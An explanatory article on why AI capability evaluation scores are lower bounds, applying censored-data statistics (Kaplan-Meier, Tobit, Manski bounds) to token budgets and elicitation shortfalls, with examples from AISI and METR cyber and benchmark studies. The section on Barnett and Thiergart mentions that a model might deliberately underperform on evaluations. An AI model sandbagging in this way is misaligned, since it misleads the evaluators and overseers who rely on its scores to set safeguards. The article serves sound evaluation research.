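# Capability Evaluation Scores as Lower Bounds: What Censored Data Can and Cannot Show

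## What a capability score shows, and why it is read as a lower bound

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The evaluator, who may work for the model's developer or an outside body, gives the model tasks and counts how many it completes. The tasks might be fixing software, solving mathematical problems or breaking into a practice computer network. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and companies and governments use them to judge whether the model needs extra safeguards.

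A capability score depends on the model and on how the evaluator ran the test. Clearer instructions, better tools or more compute can raise the score of an unchanged model. Researchers therefore read a score as a lower bound on ability. It shows that the model can do at least this much under some conditions, but not how much more it could do.

### One evaluation from start to finish

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In one part of a larger study, its researchers tested Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 on a benchmark called TerminalBench. Their paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), describes the procedure in unusual detail.

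1. The researchers took the version of the model that Anthropic released in February 2026 and set it to a high level of reasoning effort.
2. They chose 86 of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.0, which a model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. They left out three tasks whose scoring program did not report results reliably.
3. They connected the model to a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and runs it through many steps. This one let the model run commands and Python code, read the output and choose its next step. When the accumulated text passed 130,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary written by the model.
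4. They set a token budget of 10 million tokens per run, counting everything the model read and wrote.
5. They ran each task ten times. In five of the runs the model learned after each answer whether it was right, and in the other five it received only an acknowledgement. It could submit up to 999 answers in a run, though the run ended early if it kept repeating itself.
6. Test programs supplied with each task checked the answers. A run scored 1 if any answer passed and 0 if none did, and the score was the average over runs.

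A single run with the full budget solved about 66% of the TerminalBench tasks, averaged over the six models in the study. McFadyen and colleagues then used the same records to calculate the result of splitting that budget among ten shorter runs and counting a task as solved if any run solved it. The figure rose to 72%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the same change raised the figure from 42% to 61%. The models, tasks and total number of tokens were the same in both calculations.

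Elicitation is everything evaluators do to get a model to perform as well as it can, including prompts, tools, repeated attempts, and fine-tuning (further training on a particular kind of task). Evaluators seldom do all they could. For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, evaluators gave GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, 70 cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI said this set-up probably understated the model's maximum performance slightly, because its staff had not tried any elicitation specific to the model.

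### The ceiling, the floor and the shortfall

To say how far a score lies below a model's maximum, one first has to define the maximum. Let M be a model and e one method of elicitation, meaning a complete recipe of prompts, tools, training and attempts. For a fixed set of tasks, let S(M, e) be the expected score: the average that the model would reach if an evaluator repeated the test with that recipe very many times. Let E be a class of such methods and b a budget. The ceiling is then

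C(M, E, b) = the highest S(M, e) over all methods e in E that cost at most b.

If no single method is best, the ceiling is the value that the methods approach but never exceed. For example, E might be "any prompt and any publicly available scaffold, with no further training", and b might be $100 per task.

In a July 2026 review of capability metrics, METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, treated spending as money, tokens or time. The choice of unit matters because two evaluations with the same token budget can differ greatly in cost. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's simulated networks cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and about $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro.

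Now suppose an evaluator used one particular method, e₀, that belongs to E and costs no more than b. Its expected score is one of the values among which the ceiling is the highest, so

S(M, e₀) ≤ C(M, E, b).

The left-hand side is called the floor because it is a lower bound on the ceiling. The gap between the two is the shortfall. If the ceiling is 80% and the evaluator's method yields 66%, the shortfall is 14 points, but the evaluator sees only the 66%. A few lucky runs can also push an observed score above S(M, e₀). Confidence limits account for that error but not for the shortfall.

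### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model can do a task, within E and b, if at least one method in E gets it to succeed using at most b. A single genuine success proves that such a method exists. Showing that the model cannot do the task would require showing that every method in E fails. An evaluator who has tried twenty prompts with each of two scaffolds has checked forty methods from a class too large to count.

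AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network. The two models in the title compromised the network in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The successful runs show that both models could compromise the network as AISI had set it up. GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed because it lacks the ability, or because it needed a scaffold or a budget that it did not get.

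Some past failures turned out to reflect how the model was tested rather than a lack of ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a case involving buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. In the first results from the benchmark CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of them. Project Naptime later put the same model into a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. As an estimate of the model's ability, the 5% was too low by a factor of at least fourteen.

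A failed test is still some evidence that a model lacks an ability. Suppose an evaluator thinks the model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it, and that the test would bring out the ability half the time if it were there. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability falls from one half to one third. If the test would bring it out nine times in ten, the chance falls to one in eleven. But nobody knows how often their test would bring out an ability that is there. According to Barnett and Thiergart, no principled method exists for telling whether an evaluator has elicited a capability as well as possible.

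Success on a test shows capability only on tasks like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test will probably answer about 60% of further questions from the same source. Real attacks do not come from that source, and performance on them could be considerably higher. The score is a lower bound for the test, and treating it as a lower bound for real-world performance requires a further argument that the test tasks resemble real ones.

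### Which users a floor covers

Floors carry over from some conditions to others according to a simple rule. If every method in E is also in a larger class E′, and b is no greater than b′, then

C(M, E, b) ≤ C(M, E′, b′).

A lower bound found with few methods and little money also holds for anyone who has those methods and more, and at least as much money. They can use every method the evaluators could, so their best score cannot be lower.

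A lower bound measured with a large token budget does not generally hold for a smaller one. A success that took 50 million tokens does not show what a user limited to 2 million can achieve. But if the record shows that a run capped at 50 million tokens solved the task after 1.5 million, the same run would have succeeded with a cap of 2 million, so the lower bound holds for the smaller budget too.

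A score is also a lower bound only for people with at least the access the evaluators had. AISI ran the Zero Energy test with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, and it warned that the results do not reflect performance with the safeguards on. The lower bound therefore applies to the developer, and would apply to a thief who obtained the models and removed their safeguards, but not to a member of the public using the ordinary product. McFadyen and colleagues similarly treat results at high budgets as informative about well-resourced actors, and results at low budgets as informative about what poorer ones could do.

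To apply the rule, a reader has to know what resources the evaluator used, and published reports often omit this. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that reported results on the benchmarks in their study. Of these, 42 gave no token budget and 28 did not state how many answers the model could submit. Readers of those reports have a lower bound but cannot tell whom it applies to.

As people invent new elicitation methods and token prices fall, the methods and budget available to a given user tend to grow. A lower bound measured in 2025 still holds for the same model in 2027, but an upper bound may not, because it applied to a smaller class of methods and a smaller budget. This matters most for models that anyone can download, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

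### Barnett and Thiergart's argument

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made an early general statement of this position in December 2024. They argued that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability, but that the current approach of inferring ability from observed behaviour cannot establish upper bounds, because a model that has failed a task might succeed with further training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with it. They added that a model can learn a skill from material in its prompt, so one that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might still acquire the missing skills while working on the whole task.

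Barnett and Thiergart argue that how much this matters depends on where the danger comes from. For misuse, the relevant ceiling is what attackers could get the model to do with their methods and money. Evaluators therefore need to be better than the attackers at finding what the model can do, but they don't need to find everything. This is possible in principle if they have something the attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the right to fine-tune it. The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's parameters or someone steals them. It is also doubtful against a state, whose abilities are largely secret. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluations at the time did not meet this standard and were extremely likely to miss important routes to harm or fail to draw out what the model could do.

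A system that acts on its own against its developers' wishes is a harder case. What the model can do unprompted also matters, and it might find uses for its abilities that no evaluator thought to try. There is no human opponent whose skill sets the standard. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) concluded in a companion paper, *Declare and Justify*, that evaluators would have to get close to the model's "true limit", and that nobody yet knew how to justify claiming that they had. The model might also underperform on purpose. Fine-tuning may correct for that where people can supply examples of good performance, but not where the model's abilities exceed anything people can demonstrate.

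The argument is sound about the direction of the error but gives little idea of its size. The jump from 5% to 100% is one striking case, but Barnett and Thiergart themselves observed that scores on other benchmarks rose steadily as people improved their methods on an unchanged model.

By July 2026, AISI, an official evaluator, had made the lower-bound reading part of its working advice. Its *More compute, more capability* describes a model's ability as a curve of score against compute, and calls the reported score a lower bound whenever the curve is still rising when the test stops. This condition concerns only the budget. A flat curve suggests that more tokens would not help with that scaffold, but a different scaffold might still do better. McFadyen and colleagues gave the same warning about the flat curves in their own data.

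### Whether a "true ceiling" means anything

Some people object that a model's true ceiling doesn't exist, so a score can't be a lower bound on it. If "any method at all" is allowed, an evaluator could train the model on the answers or write a scaffold that contains them, and every model would score 100%. If spending is unlimited, there may be no maximum. METR makes the related point that the score at which a model's performance levels off "will not be well-defined if the score function never plateaus".

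The objection applies to a ceiling with no conditions attached, but it fails once E and b are specified. For a given model and set of tasks, all prompts and public scaffolds as of a certain date, and a budget of $100 per task, there is a definite highest expected score, even though nobody knows it. McFadyen and colleagues limit their claim in this way, presenting their results as a lower bound on what "simple, general, and reproducible" methods can elicit, without considering specialised scaffolds.

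"What a skilled criminal group could do within a year" does not define an exact class of methods, so two evaluators might include different ones. They would then be estimating slightly different ceilings, but each could state which methods their ceiling covers.

### Why safety decisions need an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure for testing for a dangerous capability in four steps. Evaluators identify ways the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, try to get the model to perform them, and trigger some action, such as withholding the model, if it succeeds. If the model fails the tests, the developer assumes that it is unlikely to have the dangerous ability and goes ahead, though this step is usually left unstated.

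In *GPT 5 6 August Updates*, published in August 2026, OpenAI reported that neither of the models it had assessed reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and that it had therefore applied the same safeguards as for GPT-5.6. It tested the models at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Maximum effort removes one likely cause of a low score, and the result may well be the highest among the model's own settings. But it is still only a lower bound on what the model could achieve with methods such as other scaffolds, more attempts or fine-tuning.

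The decision to apply only ordinary safeguards rests on the claim that the model's ceiling is below the threshold. A score below the threshold does not establish this, though a score above it would refute it. If the threshold is 50% and the evaluator reports 40%, the ceiling could be 41%, where ordinary safeguards are enough, or 95%, where they are not. Any safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that relies only on tests the system failed has the same gap.

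## Censored, truncated and one-sided measurements

Medical researchers and engineers worked with lower bounds long before AI evaluators did. When a study ends with a patient still alive, or a test ends with a machine part still working, they know only the minimum time that the patient will survive or the part will last. Statisticians have worked out what we can conclude from such data alone and what requires further assumptions. Some of their results also apply to capability scores.

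### Right-censoring

Huntington disease is an inherited brain disease that a genetic test can predict long before symptoms appear. Researchers follow people who carry the gene to learn how long it takes before they are diagnosed, but most participants are still undiagnosed when the study ends. *Accounting for Heavy Censoring in Evaluating the Risk Stratification Abilities* (Grosser, Foes and colleagues, 2026) lists four such studies. In the largest, 88% of 5,173 participants had no recorded diagnosis, and even in the study with the most complete data, 77% had none.

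Let T be the time from enrolment to diagnosis. Let C be the time from enrolment to the end of observation, whether the study closed or the person left it. For each person the researchers record

W = min(T, C)

and an indicator δ, which is 1 if the diagnosis came first and 0 if observation ended first. When δ = 0, they know only that T is greater than C. Statisticians call such a value right-censored.

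Token budgets produce data of the same form. Here T is the number of tokens a model needs to solve a task, and C is the number at which the evaluator stops the run. In an invented example, one model with one scaffold makes six runs on tasks of one kind. It solves the task in three runs, after 1, 3 and 8 million tokens, and the evaluator stops the other three at 2, 5 and 10 million.

Averaging all six figures gives 4.8 million tokens, which underestimates the average needed for a solution because each stopped run would have needed more than its recorded figure. In general, W is never greater than T, so the average of W cannot exceed the average of T. Averaging only the three solved runs gives an even lower figure, 4 million. Runs that need many tokens are the most likely to hit their limit, so excluding the stopped runs excludes mostly long ones.

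A better estimate uses the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under a proposed distribution of T. Let f(t) be the density of that distribution and S(t) the survival probability, meaning the chance that T is greater than t. A solved run contributes the density at its recorded value, and a stopped run contributes the probability of lasting beyond it:

L = ∏ f(wᵢ)^δᵢ × S(wᵢ)^(1−δᵢ).

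*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) explains that a censored value c represents the whole region above c, not an event at c.

Suppose the model has the same chance λ of finding the solution in each million tokens, however long it has already worked. Then f(t) = λe^(−λt) and S(t) = e^(−λt). The six runs used 29 million tokens in total and three ended in a solution, so L = λ³e^(−29λ). L is largest at λ = 3/29, which makes the average of T about 9.7 million tokens. Treating the stopped runs as solved had given half of that. The 9.7 million figure depends on assuming that the chance stays constant, including beyond 10 million tokens, where there are no data.

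Drug trials for Huntington disease can save money by enrolling people who are close to diagnosis. Grosser and colleagues calculated how many participants a trial would need if its planners chose them by a measure that ignored censoring, as earlier studies had. A trial of that size would be too small to detect a treatment effect reliably.

### Tobin's model

Economists met the problem in household budgets. Amemiya (1982), in *Tobit Models*, traces their work on it to a 1958 paper by James Tobin on spending on durable goods. Many households had spent nothing, and since nobody can spend less than nothing, the data piled up at zero. Tobin assumed an underlying quantity

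y* = x′β + u,

where x holds a household's characteristics, β their effects, and u is a normally distributed error. The recorded spending y equals y* when y* is positive and zero otherwise. As in the survival likelihood, a household that bought something contributes a density, and one that bought nothing contributes the probability that y* is zero or less. Tobin fitted the model to 735 households, with the age of the head of the household and its liquid assets as the explanatory variables.

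Tobin's limit is at the bottom of the scale and a token budget is at the top, but the mathematics is the same with the signs reversed. Amemiya shows that ordinary regression on such data is biased whether the analyst keeps the observations at the limit or drops them. He also reports Greene's result that, if the analyst keeps them and the explanatory variables are normally distributed, the estimated slope is about the true slope multiplied by the share of observations not at the limit. Suppose an evaluator plots tokens used against task length, and half of the runs sit at a common budget limit. Under Greene's conditions, the fitted line would have about half the true slope, and the evaluator would underestimate how fast token needs grow with task length.

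### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

Tobin's method and the constant-chance calculation both assume a particular shape for the distribution. Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, showed how to estimate the survival curve without assuming one. They had in mind patients who lose contact with a clinic and vacuum tubes that somebody breaks during a test.

The method goes through the records in order of size. At each solution, it calculates what share of the runs still going just before that point remained unsolved. It then multiplies these shares together. A stopped run counts as still going only until the evaluator stops it.

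| Millions of tokens | What happened | Runs still going just before | Share remaining unsolved | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved | 6 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 2 | Stopped | 5 | – | 83% |
| 3 | Solved | 4 | 3/4 | 63% |
| 5 | Stopped | 3 | – | 63% |
| 8 | Solved | 2 | 1/2 | 31% |
| 10 | Stopped | 1 | – | 31% |

The estimated share of tasks still unsolved after 8 million tokens is 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 31%. Counting every stopped run as a failure would give 50%, but that treats the run stopped at 2 million as though it had continued to 8 million without success. The historical article *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* describes the same mistake in medicine, where survival estimates are too high if researchers assume that patients with short follow-up all lived to the end of the study.

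Dropping the stopped runs errs in the other direction. All three remaining runs ended in a solution, so the estimated unsolved share would be zero. Kaplan and Meier give an example with 1,100 items on test, 250 of which were still working when their observation ended after one year. Leaving out those 250 gives an estimated two-year survival rate of 1.8%, compared with 12.7% using Kaplan and Meier's method.

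With only six runs, the 31% has a standard error of about 25 percentage points by Kaplan and Meier's variance formula. More runs would reduce that error but would not show what happens beyond 10 million tokens. When the longest observation is censored, Kaplan and Meier say only that the curve beyond that point lies between zero and its last value. The unsolved share at any larger budget, such as 20 million tokens, could therefore be anything from 0% to 31%.

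A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its value. Runs that all stop at 10 million tokens or earlier do not identify the unsolved share at 20 million. A thousand more such runs would not change that, so researchers would need longer ones. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, makes the general point that a larger sample reduces sampling error, but an identification problem remains until researchers collect a different and better type of data.

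Kaplan and Meier advised against extrapolating a survival curve even when it looks flat. If half of a sample dies within a day and the other half is alive after 1,000 days, they wrote, one should report 50% as the share surviving at 1,000 days rather than the share that survives forever. Similarly, if a model's success rate has stopped rising at 10 million tokens, an evaluator should report it as the rate at 10 million tokens rather than the highest rate the model can reach.

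Censoring affects some summaries of the distribution less than others. In the six runs, the curve falls below 50% at 8 million tokens, so the estimated median is 8 million. The missing part of the curve affects the mean but not this median. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, also found that medians and other quantiles can still be scored soundly, but forecasts of the mean cannot, when forecasts of floods and strong winds extend only a fixed number of hours ahead. Kaplan and Meier mention a substitute, the mean up to a stated limit. For the six runs and a limit of 10 million, it is 6.4 million tokens, the average amount a run would use if the evaluator always stopped at 10 million.

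A run can also end in a wrong answer. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of language models under token limits, codes each response as finished and correct, finished and incorrect, or cut off. Only a cut-off response is censored. An evaluator who coded wrong answers as censored would estimate how often the model would succeed if wrong answers never ended a run, rather than how often it does succeed.

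### Truncation

Censored cases stay in the data with a partial value. Under truncation, cases beyond some limit are missing altogether, and the analyst does not know how many there were. A leaderboard is censored if it lists every model but shows only "below 50%" for the weak ones, and truncated if it lists only models scoring above 50%. Amemiya makes the same distinction for Tobin's model, where the data are truncated if the analyst sees neither the spending nor the characteristics of households that bought nothing.

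In the likelihood, each published score now contributes its density divided by the probability of being published, f(x)/P(X > 50%). If scores were normally distributed with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, the average published score would be about 58%. A reader who knew only the published scores could not estimate the mean of 50% without assuming how the unpublished scores were distributed.

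Truncation can also occur at the start of observation. Kaplan and Meier consider items that come under observation only after their lifetimes have begun, where the researcher does not know about those that died earlier. For example, a hospital study that enrols patients on arrival has no record of people who died before they got there.

METR's published results can look like truncated data because they omit some models. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat METR's reporting as "a complete record of the most capable models". METR has limited capacity, skips some releases, and prioritises evaluations that inform judgements about the risks of autonomous AI. The version with updates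 to May 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate.

This is selective reporting, and those three models are cases with a missing outcome. It isn't truncation in the strict sense, because readers know that the models exist and METR did not leave them out for having time horizons beyond a cut-off.

Unreleased models come closer to truncation, because METR publishes an estimate only once a model is public, and outsiders may not know how many others exist. Even then, models are excluded because they are unreleased, not because of the length of their time horizons. If developers tended to hold back their most capable models, the effect would be much like truncation at the top, and the highest published figure would understate what existing models can do.

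### When stopping depends on the outcome

The Kaplan-Meier estimate of 31% assumes that the stopped runs would have gone on like the runs that continued past the same point. This is true if the stopping point C is independent of T, a condition called independent censoring. If the timing of the stop depends on T, the censoring is informative. Kaplan and Meier warned that the independence assumption "deserves careful scrutiny" in practice.

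The assumption holds automatically when every run has the same budget, since a constant cannot depend on anything. If all six runs had been allowed 10 million tokens, the evaluator could have just counted the solutions. The assumption can fail when limits differ, for example if an evaluator gives harder tasks larger budgets or a researcher watching the runs stops those that seem to be making no progress.

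*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) separates the two cases in records of AI agent runs. It treats runs as censored if they ended because the agent reached a step limit that the test software had fixed in advance. It excludes runs from its censored scoring if they ended because the software could not parse the agent's output, since such a failure may be related to how the agent would have done on the task.

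An analyst cannot tell from the records alone which kind of censoring produced them. Kaplan and Meier noted this in 1958, and *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (Tsiatis, 1975) gave a general proof. Tsiatis considered animals exposed to several causes of death, where each animal has a potential survival time for each cause and the researcher sees only the earliest. Censoring has the same structure, with the end of observation as one of the causes. Tsiatis proved that for any pattern of observed deaths, there is a model with independent causes that reproduces it exactly. A perfect fit from a model that assumes independence is therefore no evidence that the assumption is true.

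The resulting error can be large. In Tsiatis's illustration the two potential survival times have the joint survival function

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − θt₁t₂),

where θ controls how strongly they depend on each other. If the first cause were the only one, the share of animals alive at age 10 would be e^(−1), or 37%, whatever the value of θ. For θ = 0.02, an analyst with unlimited data who assumed independence would calculate 14%.

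Kaplan and Meier pointed out that an analyst can group runs by limit and compare the groups if every run's limit was set in advance and recorded, including the limits of runs that ended in a solution. If runs with large budgets solve fewer tasks in their first 2 million tokens than runs with small budgets, the budgets are related to difficulty. Measured characteristics of the cases can also help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds for two common families of models when such characteristics are included. Both methods need information that evaluators would have to publish with their scores.

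### Reporting the range

An analyst can bound the share of the six runs that would have remained unsolved at 8 million tokens without assuming independence. If the two runs stopped at 2 and 5 million tokens were both about to succeed, only one of the six would have remained unsolved, or 17%. If neither would have succeeded by 8 million, three would have remained unsolved, or 50%. The six records are compatible with both cases and with the 31% in between.

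A. V. Peterson published this kind of limit in general form in 1976. Bedford and Meilijson (1995), in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, state it for two variables. Leaving aside ties, it is

P(T ≤ t, T < C) ≤ P(T ≤ t) ≤ P(T ≤ t, T < C) + P(C ≤ t, C < T).

The share of runs solved by t is at least the share the evaluator saw solved by then, and at most that share plus the share stopped by then. For the six runs at 8 million tokens, these limits are 3/6 and 5/6. They cannot be tighter without further assumptions, because each value between them is possible under some relationship between T and C. An evaluator who counts stopped runs as failures gets the lower limit. This figure usually underestimates the solved share, but, allowing for sampling error, it is a valid lower bound regardless of why the runs stopped.

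Real data can produce similarly wide limits. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, studied 167 men from a prostate cancer trial who had died of cardiovascular causes. They estimated the survival curve for heart attack, treating deaths from stroke or pulmonary embolism as censored. At 51 months the Kaplan-Meier estimate was 31%, and Peterson's limits were 17% and 43%.

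Slud and Rubinstein also tried a weaker assumption than independence, that censored patients would later have died at between half and twice the rate of those still under observation. This narrowed the range to 26–36%. Applying the same assumption to the stopped runs in the six-run example gives an unsolved share of 26–37%.

The harm done by assuming independence varies. Slud and Rubinstein calculated its effect in many artificial populations and found serious errors only where censoring was heavy and the rates of death and of leaving the study were strongly linked. In one such population, the true survival share was 20%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate was 31% when the groups with the highest death rates were also the quickest to leave the study, and 9% when they were the slowest. Bedford and Meilijson were more worried. In an example with two kinds of machine failure, assuming independence gave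 the most optimistic result, the lowest failure rate compatible with the data. If the event is a model solving a dangerous task, underestimating its rate in the same way would make the model seem less capable than it is.

Economists have developed a general method for reporting the range of values consistent with the data. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) starts with missing outcomes. Suppose an evaluator sets 100 tasks, loses the results of 20 to a computer fault, and finds that the model solved 48 of the remaining 80. The usual score is 60%, which assumes that the model did equally well on the lost tasks. Without that assumption, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 48%, if it failed all the lost tasks, to 68%, if it solved them all.

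In general, if an outcome must lie between g₀ and g₁, and a share p of outcomes is missing, the mean lies between

(1 − p) × m + p × g₀ and (1 − p) × m + p × g₁,

where m is the mean of the observed outcomes. The range is wide when much is missing, and if the outcome has no maximum, the mean has no upper limit at all. That is the position with the average number of tokens to a solution, since a stopped run might have needed any amount.

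Manski's approach is to report this range first and then show how each added assumption narrows it. But under what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of ..." People who disagree about the lost tasks can still agree on the range of 48% to 68%, and anyone who prefers 60% can see which assumption produced it.

*Bounds in competing risks models and the war on cancer* applies such ranges to the lack of progress in US cancer mortality between the early 1970s and 2000. Deaths from cardiovascular disease fell sharply over the same period, so people who would once have died of heart disease may have lived long enough to die of cancer. The causes of the two diseases are probably related, so the study derives bounds on the cancer trend instead of assuming that the two risks are independent.

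### How far capability scores resemble censored data

A token budget produces censored data in the ordinary sense. The evaluator knows the stopping point because they chose it. Some runs end in a solution, and for those the evaluator knows T exactly. AISI can therefore fit curves to its token data, treating the stopped runs as censored.

Weak elicitation also holds a score down, but the resemblance is looser. Call the model's ceiling K, to keep it apart from the censoring time C, and let u be the shortfall. The expected score is then

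s = K − u, with u ≥ 0.

An evaluator who stops a run knows what ended the measurement and at what point. But when a model scores 66%, nobody set 66% as a limit, and nobody knows how large u is.

Capability scores also have no equivalent of δ, because no score is marked as having reached the ceiling. In a medical study, some patients have the event, and their exact event times give the survival curve its shape. If an analyst entered the scores of ten models as censored values anyway, the likelihood would be a product of survival probabilities, which is maximized by any distribution entirely above the highest score. The Kaplan-Meier curve would stay at 100% up to that score and be undefined after it. Neither method would add to what the analyst already knew, that each model's ceiling is at least as high as its score.

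The assumption of independence also fails. A run stopped at 10 million tokens leaves the same record whether it needed 12 million or 200 million, but a model with a ceiling of 95% will usually score higher under a poor method than a model with a ceiling of 70%. The recorded score therefore depends on the ceiling that the evaluator wants to measure, as in informative censoring. Scores obtained with one method may still rank models correctly, but only if their shortfalls are similar enough to preserve the order. A scaffold that suits one company's models better than another's could reverse the ranking.

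It is therefore more accurate to treat a score as an interval that starts at the score and extends upwards. For a time horizon of two hours, the interval is [2 hours, ∞). For a score of 66%, it ends at 100% only because the scale does. This is Manski's range for the case where we know only that u is not negative.

An analyst can narrow the interval by making an assumption about the shortfall, u. If u is at most 15 points, a score of 66% means the ceiling is between 66% and 81%. The upper figure is only as credible as the 15-point limit, and the score is not evidence for that limit. Frontier estimation, a method from economics, instead assumes a shape for the distribution of one-sided shortfalls. When a model has several scores, the combined interval starts at the highest one. Whether agreement among the scores justifies a stronger conclusion depends on how the evaluators' shortfalls are related.

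An evaluation can have both problems at once. All six runs used the same scaffold. If censoring is independent, the model solves an estimated 69% of the tasks within 8 million tokens; without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 50% to 83%. These figures apply only to that scaffold, so the model could solve more than 83% with a different one.

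## Runs stopped by a compute budget

A token budget is the easiest to study of the factors that keep a score below the ceiling, because an evaluator can raise it and test again. AISI did this on seven sets of tasks during 2026. Scores on some sets were still rising at the largest budget it tried, while the extra tokens barely raised scores on others.

As in the previous section, T is the number of tokens a model needs to solve a task in a given run. The evaluator observes it only if it is no greater than the budget, here called b. T may even be infinite, since some runs would never succeed however long they continued. The score at budget b is

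F(b) = P(T ≤ b),

the share of runs that succeed within the budget. It equals the share that would ever succeed only if every run still unsolved at b would have gone on failing.

When every run has the same budget b, F(b) is a sound measure of success within b. But the same budget allows much less room on long tasks than on short ones. A budget of 2.5 million tokens is 25 times what a 100,000-token task requires and a quarter of what a 10-million-token task requires. Runs on long tasks are therefore stopped earlier relative to the work required, which makes the censoring informative across tasks. An evaluator who counts stopped runs as failures will underrate the model on long tasks, which are the ones that determine how long a task it can manage.

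### AISI's experiments

Small budgets made sense for older models. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, these models tended to lose track of their work or fail to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly just cost more. AISI and Irregular tested models released by the end of November 2025 on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps in which the model acts and sees the result). Success rates kept rising with the budget, especially for the newer models. Models needed a budget above 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of AISI's tasks.

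AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. An average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. The expense comes from repeating such runs over many tasks.

Irregular proposed choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This ratio falls at first as the budget grows, then rises as runs continue without making progress. But the budget that minimizes it may be far too small to show what a model can do. In the six-run example from the previous section, the ratio is lowest at a budget of 1 million tokens, where the model uses 6 million tokens per success but solves only an estimated 17% of tasks. With a budget of 8 million, it uses 8.4 million tokens per success and solves 69%.

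McFadyen and colleagues extended the work to other fields. They ran three generations of models from each of Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks, using the procedure described earlier for TerminalBench. To find out what ordinary evaluations miss, they collected the limits that other evaluators had published and converted time and turn limits into token limits. The gains below are averages over the six models, measured from the top of the usual range of limits.

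| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain in points | Models still improving at the higher budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Some |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
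| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | One or two, depending on feedback |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | None |

The FrontierMath set had only 12 problems, so its gain amounts to fewer than two problems per model. The software gains are small partly because some evaluators already allow large budgets on those benchmarks. When AISI instead used 1 million tokens as the baseline, it reported gains of about 25% on the two software benchmarks at 10 million tokens and about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam at 5 million. It did not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. The 22% is presumably relative, because the total rise from 64,000 to 5 million tokens was only 11.9 points.

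The study also drew on earlier AISI data from two sets of hacking tests. One was a suite of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string. The other was The Last Ones, a simulated company network on which an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI expected performance to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues also found that scores were still rising at that limit for three of the five models in their data. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview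 at a high one.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI attributes the late successes to a link between how long a task takes a person and how many tokens a model needs to solve it. AISI plotted the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each task against the time a skilled person would take, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own capture-the-flag tasks. The points followed a power law, with one-minute tasks taking thousands of tokens and hour-long tasks taking millions. AISI estimates billions for a week-long task.

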